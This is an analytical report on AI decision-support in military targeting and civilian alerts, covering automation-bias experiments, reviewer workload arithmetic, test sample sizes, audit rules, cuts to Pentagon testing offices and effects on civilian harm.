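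The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. False alarms may have a different effect in war, since people who have seen a drone destroy a nearby building may take sirens more seriously, while those who hear sirens every night may be too exhausted to get up.

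Even a correct alarm can seem false to the people who hear it. If a drone threatens one of a city's 20 districts and the sirens sound everywhere, residents of the other 19 take shelter unnecessarily. Better tracking can limit the warning to the area at risk, which may be the most useful contribution AI can make to civilian alerts. That area must still be large enough to allow for the drone changing course. Jet-powered drones make it harder to choose the area, because they can reach more districts in the time people need to take shelter.

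Operators also get tired of alarms. A crew that receives 500 detections a night may mute a noisy sensor or wait for a second detection before reacting. Either response can be sensible, but it changes the effective threshold for a warning without approval, and testing the software alone would not reveal the change.

The alerting step needs its own safeguards, because it can fail even when every sensor works. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. Officials knew within minutes that there was no missile, but the correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, partly because nobody had prepared a message to cancel a false alarm.

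## How well people catch the machine's errors

Most arguments for using AI in targeting and warning depend on the assumption that a person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly on civilians and doctors, and rarely on soldiers. People resisted most of the wrong advice they received in some experiments, but in others they gave up their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements with the machine.

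### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the software labelled as a launcher. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing something the software failed to flag, such as a clinic next to the target. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

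Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students without an automated aid responded to about 97 per cent of the events they were supposed to notice, while students whose aid failed to report the same events responded to about 59 per cent. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The reviewers of the Minab school may have made this kind of error if, as reported, they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

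The recent experiments closest to targeting measure only errors of commission, so they don't show how often people miss something the software has also missed.

### Experiments on identifying targets

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

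Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The chance of changing after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

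The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few participants were at the expert end of the curve, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants also got just over half of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had no sound judgement of their own to give up.

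Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Their participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

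When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, these reversals cut accuracy from 72 to 54 per cent. When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A robot that gave its opinion only in a text box changed minds almost as often as a talking humanoid one, which suggests that a plain label on a map could have a similar effect.

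The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Horowitz and Kahn's 23 per cent includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. With only two possible answers and random advice, the adviser would have disagreed about half the time. If people rarely changed their answer when the adviser agreed, they changed it in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

The remaining gap may come from how easily people could check the advice. Participants in the aircraft task could usually compare the aircraft with a guide, but the symbols in Holbrook's task had disappeared. Similarly, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. An officer reading a summary of intercepts he cannot open is more like Holbrook's participants.

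Deferring to a second opinion can also be reasonable. Suppose an observer is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the observer should expect the robot to be right about 61 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to switch. If the robot's answers are random, the observer is right in 72 per cent of disagreements and should never switch. Holbrook's participants went wrong mainly by assuming that the robot was competent. They had no feedback to correct that assumption, and reviewers may not get any during a campaign either.

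### How far civilians can stand for officers

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. Their later work gives reason to doubt this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

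In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice results. Using the civilians to predict the cadets' behaviour would therefore have led to an estimate of more than twice as many errors.

Cadets are not yet officers, and a 12-minute survey is very different from a night shift at a headquarters. Ten rounds are too few for people to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Nobody knows whether real stakes would make reviewers more careful or, by adding stress, make them rely more on the software. The civilian studies are good evidence that people follow wrong advice, and more often when they are unsure, but the percentages in those studies do not apply to trained staff.

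*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes an experiment in which software pointed out possible undersea threats. Participants used the cues but detected and classified targets no better than without them. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, so a reviewer's confidence late in a shift may be a poor reason to skip a second check.

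People also defer to other people. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues, including one from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asked 295 people online to judge whether faces were real or computer-generated and gave them suggested answers. On average, participants agreed with 30 of the 40 correct suggestions and 17 of the 40 wrong ones. Whether they thought the suggestions came from AI or from people made no significant difference. Replacing the software with an analyst would therefore not be enough to make reviewers independent.

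### Language-model advice

The best evidence on language models comes from medicine, where professionals with years of training judge written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

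The doctors with flawed advice scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and could check it against the patient's details and ordinary reference works. An officer who gets a one-page brief written by a language model may not have the underlying reports or the time to find them.

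Experience only partly protects people from a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so these figures measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often real systems mislead them.

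### Distrust of good advice

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. The doctors with access scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Distrust may be one reason access helped so little, but doctors can also get poor answers by asking poor questions.

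Users often lose trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, cites cases in which this happened even though the system was still performing within the expected range. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 outputs, so users who give up after the first mistake will soon abandon most good systems.

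How much people trust a machine also depends on the task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot could judge right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them. Their distrust may have been justified, because nobody had shown that the robot's moral advice was good.

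Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to it. The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But the analysis includes 516 cadet trials, and the cadets would have received AI advice of any kind in only about 524 of the easier rounds. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include many people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. For a similar reason, cadets who started with the right answer probably abandoned it in somewhat more than 8 per cent of cases.

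The paper also cites the USS Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, though the crew seem to have misread correct data rather than distrusted it.

In targeting, distrust of the machine can endanger civilians as well as protect them. An officer who has seen many false alerts about possible schools may dismiss a correct one.

### What happens when the list grows

Testimony from actual targeting is much more limited than the experimental evidence. In an anecdote carried by GZERO Media, Katrina Manson describes one Army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The anecdote does not establish how many of the targets were wrong or whether anyone else checked them. If nearly all of them were right, the targeter was correct to accept nearly all of them.

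The anecdote fits a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues are more sceptical of reports that Lavender's users had only seconds for each decision, and consider them probably incorrect.

The table estimates the effect of a longer list under simple assumptions. It assumes that ten reviewers are on duty around the clock, which provides 14,400 minutes of work a day, and that 5 per cent of nominations are wrong. It uses Manson's figures for Maven of 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models and 5,000 after.

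| | 1,000 nominations | 5,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Wrong nominations | 50 | 250 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong approvals | 10 | 150 |

The list is five times as long, but reviewers approve 15 times as many wrong nominations. The catch rates are invented, and no published study measures how they change with review time in real targeting. Even if reviewers still caught 80 per cent of wrong nominations with 2.9 minutes for each review, 50 would get through. To still let only ten through, they would have to catch 96 per cent. To still give each nomination 14.4 minutes, the headquarters would need 50 reviewers on duty, or 150 people in eight-hour shifts.

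Even with more accurate software, more errors can get through if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose the error rate on the shorter list falls from 5 to 2 per cent, which reduces the number of wrong nominations from 50 to 20. If reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, they miss 12 wrong nominations, two more than before. They might well relax, because errors would be rarer. At 14.4 minutes per nomination, a reviewer would come across a wrong one about every five hours at the old error rate and every 12 hours at the new one, so many shifts would contain no errors.

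### When a human check adds nothing

Human approval does not protect civilians if the reviewer sees only the evidence that led to the machine's error, though officials often treat approval as a safeguard in itself. A reviewer who can only veto the machine's nominations cannot add a wrong target, so in that respect the review does not put civilians at greater risk.

Suppose that of the 50 wrong nominations, 30 have a visible fault, such as a box marked "launcher" around what is plainly a bus. The other 20 come from an outdated record or a wrongly linked intercept, and their folders contain no inconsistencies. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the visible faults leaves 26 wrong nominations. A second reviewer with the same folders and the same skill reduces this to about 21, and adding more such reviewers cannot bring it below 20. If the second reviewer instead consults a separate source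 that exposes 80 per cent of the remaining errors of both types, about five are left.

Even this assumes that the second reviewer judges the target independently. Reviewers who see that a colleague has already approved a target may defer to the colleague, as Pearson's participants did to supposed human guidance, so the second approval may not reflect a separate judgement.

Human review can indirectly cause harm when other people rely on it to catch more errors than it does. For example, a commander who expects reviewers to catch 80 per cent of errors might lower the software's threshold for nominating targets, increasing the list from 1,000 nominations with 50 errors to 1,500 with 200. The commander would then expect 40 wrong approvals. If the reviewers caught only 10 per cent of the errors, they would approve 180 wrong nominations, more than three times the 50 that would have got through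 at the old threshold without any review.

The software may also make people's own judgments less accurate. In Holbrook's first experiment, people were right more often before the robot disagreed with them than afterwards. Comparing a machine alone with a machine plus a reviewer does not measure this loss, so testers would also need a third group of people who judge the same cases without the software.

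### Explanations

An explanation might have given the Army targeter a reason to reject a target. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

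Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The ranked list had no clear benefit. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent without any explanation. The benefit of the reasoning seems to come mostly from radiologists accepting correct advice more often. The step-by-step diagnoses were also slightly more accurate (80 per cent correct, compared with 75), though the benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

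The result for ranked lists is relevant because targeting software also produces ranked lists. Pearson and colleagues cite a similar problem with fingerprint software, where examiners wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down. Neither finding proves that targeting staff do the same, but reordering a list would be a simple test.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is most useful when it leads the reviewer to evidence outside the model's own account, such as the original image or the date of a report. For example, a reviewer cannot tell from "Flagged because of its shape and its distance from a known base" whether the building is now a school.

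### Displayed uncertainty

Showing a probability helps only if users can interpret it. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* gives the example of a display that shows "59% chance of attack", which one user might treat as a coin toss and another as grounds to fire. The right response depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which the display does not show.

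Users also differ in how much they consider an adviser's reliability. Participants in the aircraft experiments were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' caution was sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A false assurance of testing would have misled the cadets more than the civilians.

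Accurate confidence scores could help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nominations have low confidence scores and contain 40 of the 50 errors. The ten reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each of these and eight minutes on each of the rest. If they then catch 90 per cent of errors in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, eight wrong nominations get through instead of ten. But if the errors are spread evenly regardless of score, 17 get through under the same plan. A headquarters that divides its reviewers' time by confidence score therefore needs evidence that the scores are accurate.

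### Training

The cadets' results are the best evidence that military education might help. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the civilians on knowledge of it. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably contributed but accept that their study cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the civilians had answered three years earlier.

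The statistical analysis also casts doubt on lessons about AI as the main reason for the difference. Once it accounted for which group people belonged to, neither their AI background nor their practice results predicted whether they followed wrong advice. If the lessons were the main reason, people who knew more about AI should have done better within each group. The relevant part of a cadet's education may be general practice in making decisions, or cadets may simply be less inclined to change their minds, since they changed fewer answers under every condition.

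The trial of doctors in Pakistan shows that a short course is not enough, because wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably after 20 hours of training. The training may have done some good, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. Mosier's study of pilots shows that experience can even make omissions more likely.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the machine's answer, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they received advice, and many still changed it.

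## Testing the system and organising the human check

Commanders, buyers and testers largely determine how many wrong nominations reviewers will catch, because they decide in advance what the software may do, how to test it, how much work each reviewer gets and what happens after a mistake.

### Permitted uses

A force that adopts targeting software should first write down what staff may use it for. "Flagging possible launchers in drone video of open country, for an analyst to check" names the task, sensor, terrain and next step, so testers know which cases to collect, whereas "finding targets" is too broad to test. The document should also list what the software does not check. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect inconsistent intelligence, and a list of the comparisons it made might have corrected that expectation.

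Writing such a document takes days. The bigger drawback is that a unit has to wait for another test before using the software for something new, such as buildings in a city.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a similar document, called a model card, before the Pentagon awards a contract. It would cover the system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. The group argues that oversight is hard to improve once a force has fielded a system. This argument is persuasive for the basic design, but a card written before the contract cannot cover later changes to software that is updated every few months.

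### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers check 300 of the software's nominations and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for a rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases. Software with a higher error rate would show at least one error in such a test at least 95 times in 100, so a clean result rules out rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10 wrong targets in 1,000.

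| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate no higher than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate no higher than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate no higher than 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If it takes an hour to establish the truth about each case from other sources, the test of 300 cases takes 300 hours, and testing a claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy takes about 3,000. These tests measure only wrong nominations. To measure missed targets, testers need a separate set of real targets that they found without the software.

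The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the force will meet. Three hundred frames from three drone flights may provide little more evidence than three independent cases. An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If only 3 of the 300 cases were former military buildings that had become schools or clinics, the software could make no errors in the test and still get more than 60 per cent of such buildings wrong in use. To measure errors on these buildings, testers need many more examples than a random sample would contain.

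### Wartime cases and new versions

Representative wartime cases are hard to get because testers often cannot find out what a target really was. The cases they can confirm tend to be the easy ones. Suppose testers can confirm 700 of 1,000 nominations and 1 per cent of those are wrong, while 10 per cent of the other 300 are wrong. A test that uses only the confirmable cases will give an error rate of 1 per cent, but the true rate for all 1,000 is 3.7 per cent.

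Exercises let testers check a system against known answers, but they rarely reproduce an enemy's deception, a displaced population or a broken network. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. He also expects most future operations to take place with poor or no connectivity. Testers of a decision-support system could cut its data feeds and check whether the map displays a warning that its information is an hour old. The report received funding from companies that sell military AI, though its testing recommendation would make their products harder to approve.

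The 300 correct answers came from the old version of the model, so they do not establish how reliable a new version is. Testers can replay the old cases within hours, which will reveal some new faults. But the replay covers only past conditions, and a developer who has seen the cases can tune the model to pass them. A fresh set of 300 would take two analysts about a month. A force has time for that if it changes models every few months, but if it accepts weekly updates, it has to decide in advance which changes require a full test.

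### Thresholds, evidence and workload

The force then sets the alert threshold by weighing the harm from a missed target against the harm from a wrong one, as with sirens and missiles. It should also count reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier example, the detector found 7 more launchers at the lowest threshold but raised 594 more false alarms. If analysts wrongly accept 5 per cent of those, about 30 wrong vehicles join the list. Staff can change a threshold in seconds, and Lavender's users reportedly lowered theirs when targets ran short, so the force should require a named officer to approve each change.

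Each nomination also needs at least one piece of evidence that comes from neither the software's output nor the image or record the software used. If every record links to its origin, tracing the sources might take ten minutes per target, which adds up to about 167 hours for 1,000 nominations. Tracing could take far longer without these links, which is a good reason to require them when buying the system.

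A workload limit protects the time reviewers have to check each nomination. If breaks and handovers take up a quarter of the time, a team with ten reviewers on duty at all times can review 720 nominations a day at 15 minutes each. When the software produces more, the commander has to add reviewers, drop the least important nominations or let them wait.

Nobody has established the right minimum time for a human check. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might let an operator notice that a track is a friendly aircraft. It would be a poor minimum for checking target lists, because even the 20-second checks reported for Lavender would meet it.

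### Ways to strengthen the review

Seeded false nominations are deliberately wrong cases that supervisors mix into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers reject 80 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the 100 cases take 25 hours to review. Supervisors can also compare catch rates at five, ten and twenty minutes per case to measure the workload limit rather than guess it. The seeds must include outdated records as well as obviously mislabelled lorries, or the measured catch rate will be too high. The software must also remove every seed before the list reaches anyone who can order a strike.

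Airport security already uses seeding. X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers who searched cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Seeding would make errors more common, so reviewers may miss fewer of them, although they may also reject more good nominations. The evidence for seeding is good but comes from other work, and its use in military targeting is still a proposal.

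A blind second reviewer judges the target without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had judged to match years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Three now decided that the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide. The experiment was tiny, but it is a good reason to hide other people's conclusions from reviewers. A reviewer asked to judge a site can still infer that somebody suspects it, so the queue should also contain ordinary buildings. Blind review roughly doubles the reviewers' work, so a force short of staff could reserve it for targets near civilians.

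An age limit removes a site from the target list if nobody has confirmed its use recently enough. If 1 per cent of sites change use each year, a two-year limit keeps the share of wrong entries at or below about 2 per cent, provided that the confirmations are correct. A list of 10,000 entries would need 5,000 confirmations a year. At half an hour each, that is 2,500 hours, or less than the work of two full-time analysts. No trial has tested an age limit, so the case for one rests on this arithmetic and on Minab. Commanders in the Minab case reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, which suggests that the limit should block approval rather than display a warning.

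Requiring human review of low-confidence cases is the safeguard least likely to work by itself. It helps only if errors tend to get low scores, and the Air Force's experimental missile detector reported high confidence even when it was wrong. The force should also put a random sample of high-confidence cases through the same review to find out whether the scores are reliable.

### Logs, audits and a limit on errors

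For every nomination, the system should record the model version, what the reviewer saw, which evidence they opened, how long they took and why they decided as they did. Software can record most of this automatically. Writing down the reason might take a reviewer one minute per nomination, which adds up to about 17 hours of work a day if there are 1,000 nominations a day.

The buyer's contract has to guarantee access to the data needed to monitor the system. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor the performance of systems that companies own. They do not document a particular case in which a company refused access, but an auditor who cannot rerun the version used on the day of a strike will struggle to explain a mistake.

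Auditors should then investigate a random sample of strikes, including apparent successes, using sources that the targeting staff did not rely on. They should also report how many cases they could not resolve. If auditors examine 300 strikes and confirm no errors but cannot resolve 30 cases, the error rate in the sample alone could still be as high as 10 per cent.

A stopping rule sets the number of errors in an audit at which the force stops using the software. Suppose the force accepts an error rate of 1 per cent, audits 100 strikes a week and stops if it finds four or more errors. At a true rate of 1 per cent, it would stop needlessly in about 2 per cent of weeks. At 5 per cent, it would stop in about 74 per cent of weeks, but at 3 per cent in only about 35 per cent. A larger sample would detect a moderately high error rate sooner. If each investigation takes six hours, auditing 100 strikes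 a week requires 15 full-time investigators. Because the results will arrive after the strikes, a single strike that kills many civilians should trigger a pause without waiting for the statistics.

A force can realistically stop using the software only if it can work without it. A headquarters that has cut most of its targeting staff may have nobody to take over. It can limit the disruption by suspending only the affected use, such as nominating buildings in towns, and by practising the slower method beforehand.

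### Cuts to US testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

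Sources disagree about how many people the office had before it shrank in mid-2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists posts by department that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. On either count, the office remains much smaller than it was. The land warfare team recovered least, falling from 19 posts to 4 and then rising to 5.

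The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. It is unclear whether the office oversees Maven.

Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. CBS News reported that the contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had received notice to end all its tasks for the office. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, though they had also streamlined some processes. Military Times points out that GAO found greater risk but did not find that a faulty system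 had reached troops because of the cuts.

Funding has fallen later than staffing. Senator Warren and other members of Congress put the budget cut at almost 80 per cent in a letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's budget table, shows $348.7 million spent in 2025, $336.1 million enacted for 2026 and $112.4 million requested for 2027, which would be a cut of two-thirds from 2026. Congress had not settled the request by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

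By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but these were the unclassified versions, and removing them makes it harder for voters to judge whether expensive weapons work.

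The Pentagon's responsible AI division is also short of staff. In February 2026 it had filled 3 of its 10 posts, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reports these GAO findings, adds that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during the reorganisation.

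### British and NATO practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers systems from planning to use and requires teams to assess ethical risks and test each system against its intended purpose. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. The organisations that buy and use the software do much of the checking themselves, whereas DOT&E sits outside the US armed services and also reports to Congress. The British arrangement puts checks closer to the users, but it depends more on their willingness to delay their own projects.

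NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. In 2022 it set up a review board to develop a certification standard, and its revised 2024 strategy called for shared testing across the alliance. NATO has also bought its own version of Maven. NATO members could pool test cases from different countries and terrains, which would be hard for any one member to collect alone.

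Both sets of rules apply to military AI in general and don't set a sample size, an acceptable error rate or a minimum review time for a targeting system. The people who run the system choose these values, which determine how strict the check will be.

### Speed in a large war

The main objection to such checks is that they take time, which an enemy can use to move or shoot. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth argued for accepting less testing: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is serious, since troops can also die because a useful system arrives late.

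Longer checks before a strike give mobile targets more time to escape. If launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and leave at random times, about 15 per cent will escape during a ten-minute check and 39 per cent during a thirty-minute check. For a building, the same delay usually makes no difference. A force can therefore match its checks to how long the target is likely to stay.

| Target | Time available | Checks that fit |
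|---|---|---|
| Fixed site on a prewar list | Months | All of them, plus a recent image before the strike |
| Newly found command post | Hours | Independent source, blind second reviewer, search for civilians |
| Launcher likely to move | Minutes | Second sensor, no-strike list, quick look for civilians |
| Incoming missile | Seconds | Tests and firing limits settled in advance |

The reply works best for fixed sites. Staff can do most of the work on them before the war, and a more thorough check of the Minab school need not have delayed the first day's strikes. It works less well when thousands of mobile targets appear at once, or when jamming cuts reviewers off from the evidence. Staff under pressure may also call a target urgent to avoid a longer check, so auditors should count how often staff call targets urgent and check whether those targets really moved. Even if staff label targets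 honestly, a commander who runs out of reviewers has to order fewer strikes or accept more mistakes.

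## Effects on civilian harm

Nobody has established whether AI support makes strikes more or less harmful to civilians. There are good reasons to expect either result, and the US military rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others.

### How AI could reduce harm

Many civilians die in strikes because attackers mistake them for fighters, misjudge what a building is used for or fail to notice civilians near the target. Others die in strikes that commanders expect to kill civilians but approve because they consider the military advantage worth it. Better software could prevent some of the mistakes, but it does not change how many civilian deaths commanders will accept.

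Software can detect people whom analysts overlook, as Maven reportedly did with the shepherd who walked into view before a drone strike. It doesn't get tired. If it takes over copying and scheduling, staff have more time to judge each target. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, quotes a Palantir spokesperson who called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted reply gives no evidence for this.

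The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes tools developed by the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One uses Maven to give commanders more information about the civilians around a target, and a defense official said it offered them a "better layer of protection". Another, an AI assistant, reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise.

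That figure measures speed and does not show whether the faster assessments found as many schools and clinics. The center also shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, so fewer people are left to check the assistant's output.

### How AI could increase harm

A force that finds targets faster can carry out more strikes, each of which puts civilians at some risk. Longer target lists also leave less time to check each target unless the force adds reviewers. When targets run short, officers can lower the software's threshold for marking someone as a target, as they reportedly did with Lavender. Analysts at the Brennan Center, quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, warn that commanders may defer too readily to the software and that seeing people as points on a screen could make soldiers less sensitive to killing.

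Better detection can also lead directly to deaths. During the US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) cites Manson's book for Maven's role. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

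If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but people mistook it for a threat. The effect of better detection on civilian harm therefore depends on whether troops treat a detection as a reason to look more closely or to fire.

### Harm per strike and total harm

AI could reduce the average number of civilians killed per strike and still increase the total if it also leads to more strikes. Suppose 100 strikes kill 20 civilians. If AI halves the deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes, 300 strikes will kill 30 civilians. When deaths per strike are halved, the total falls only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

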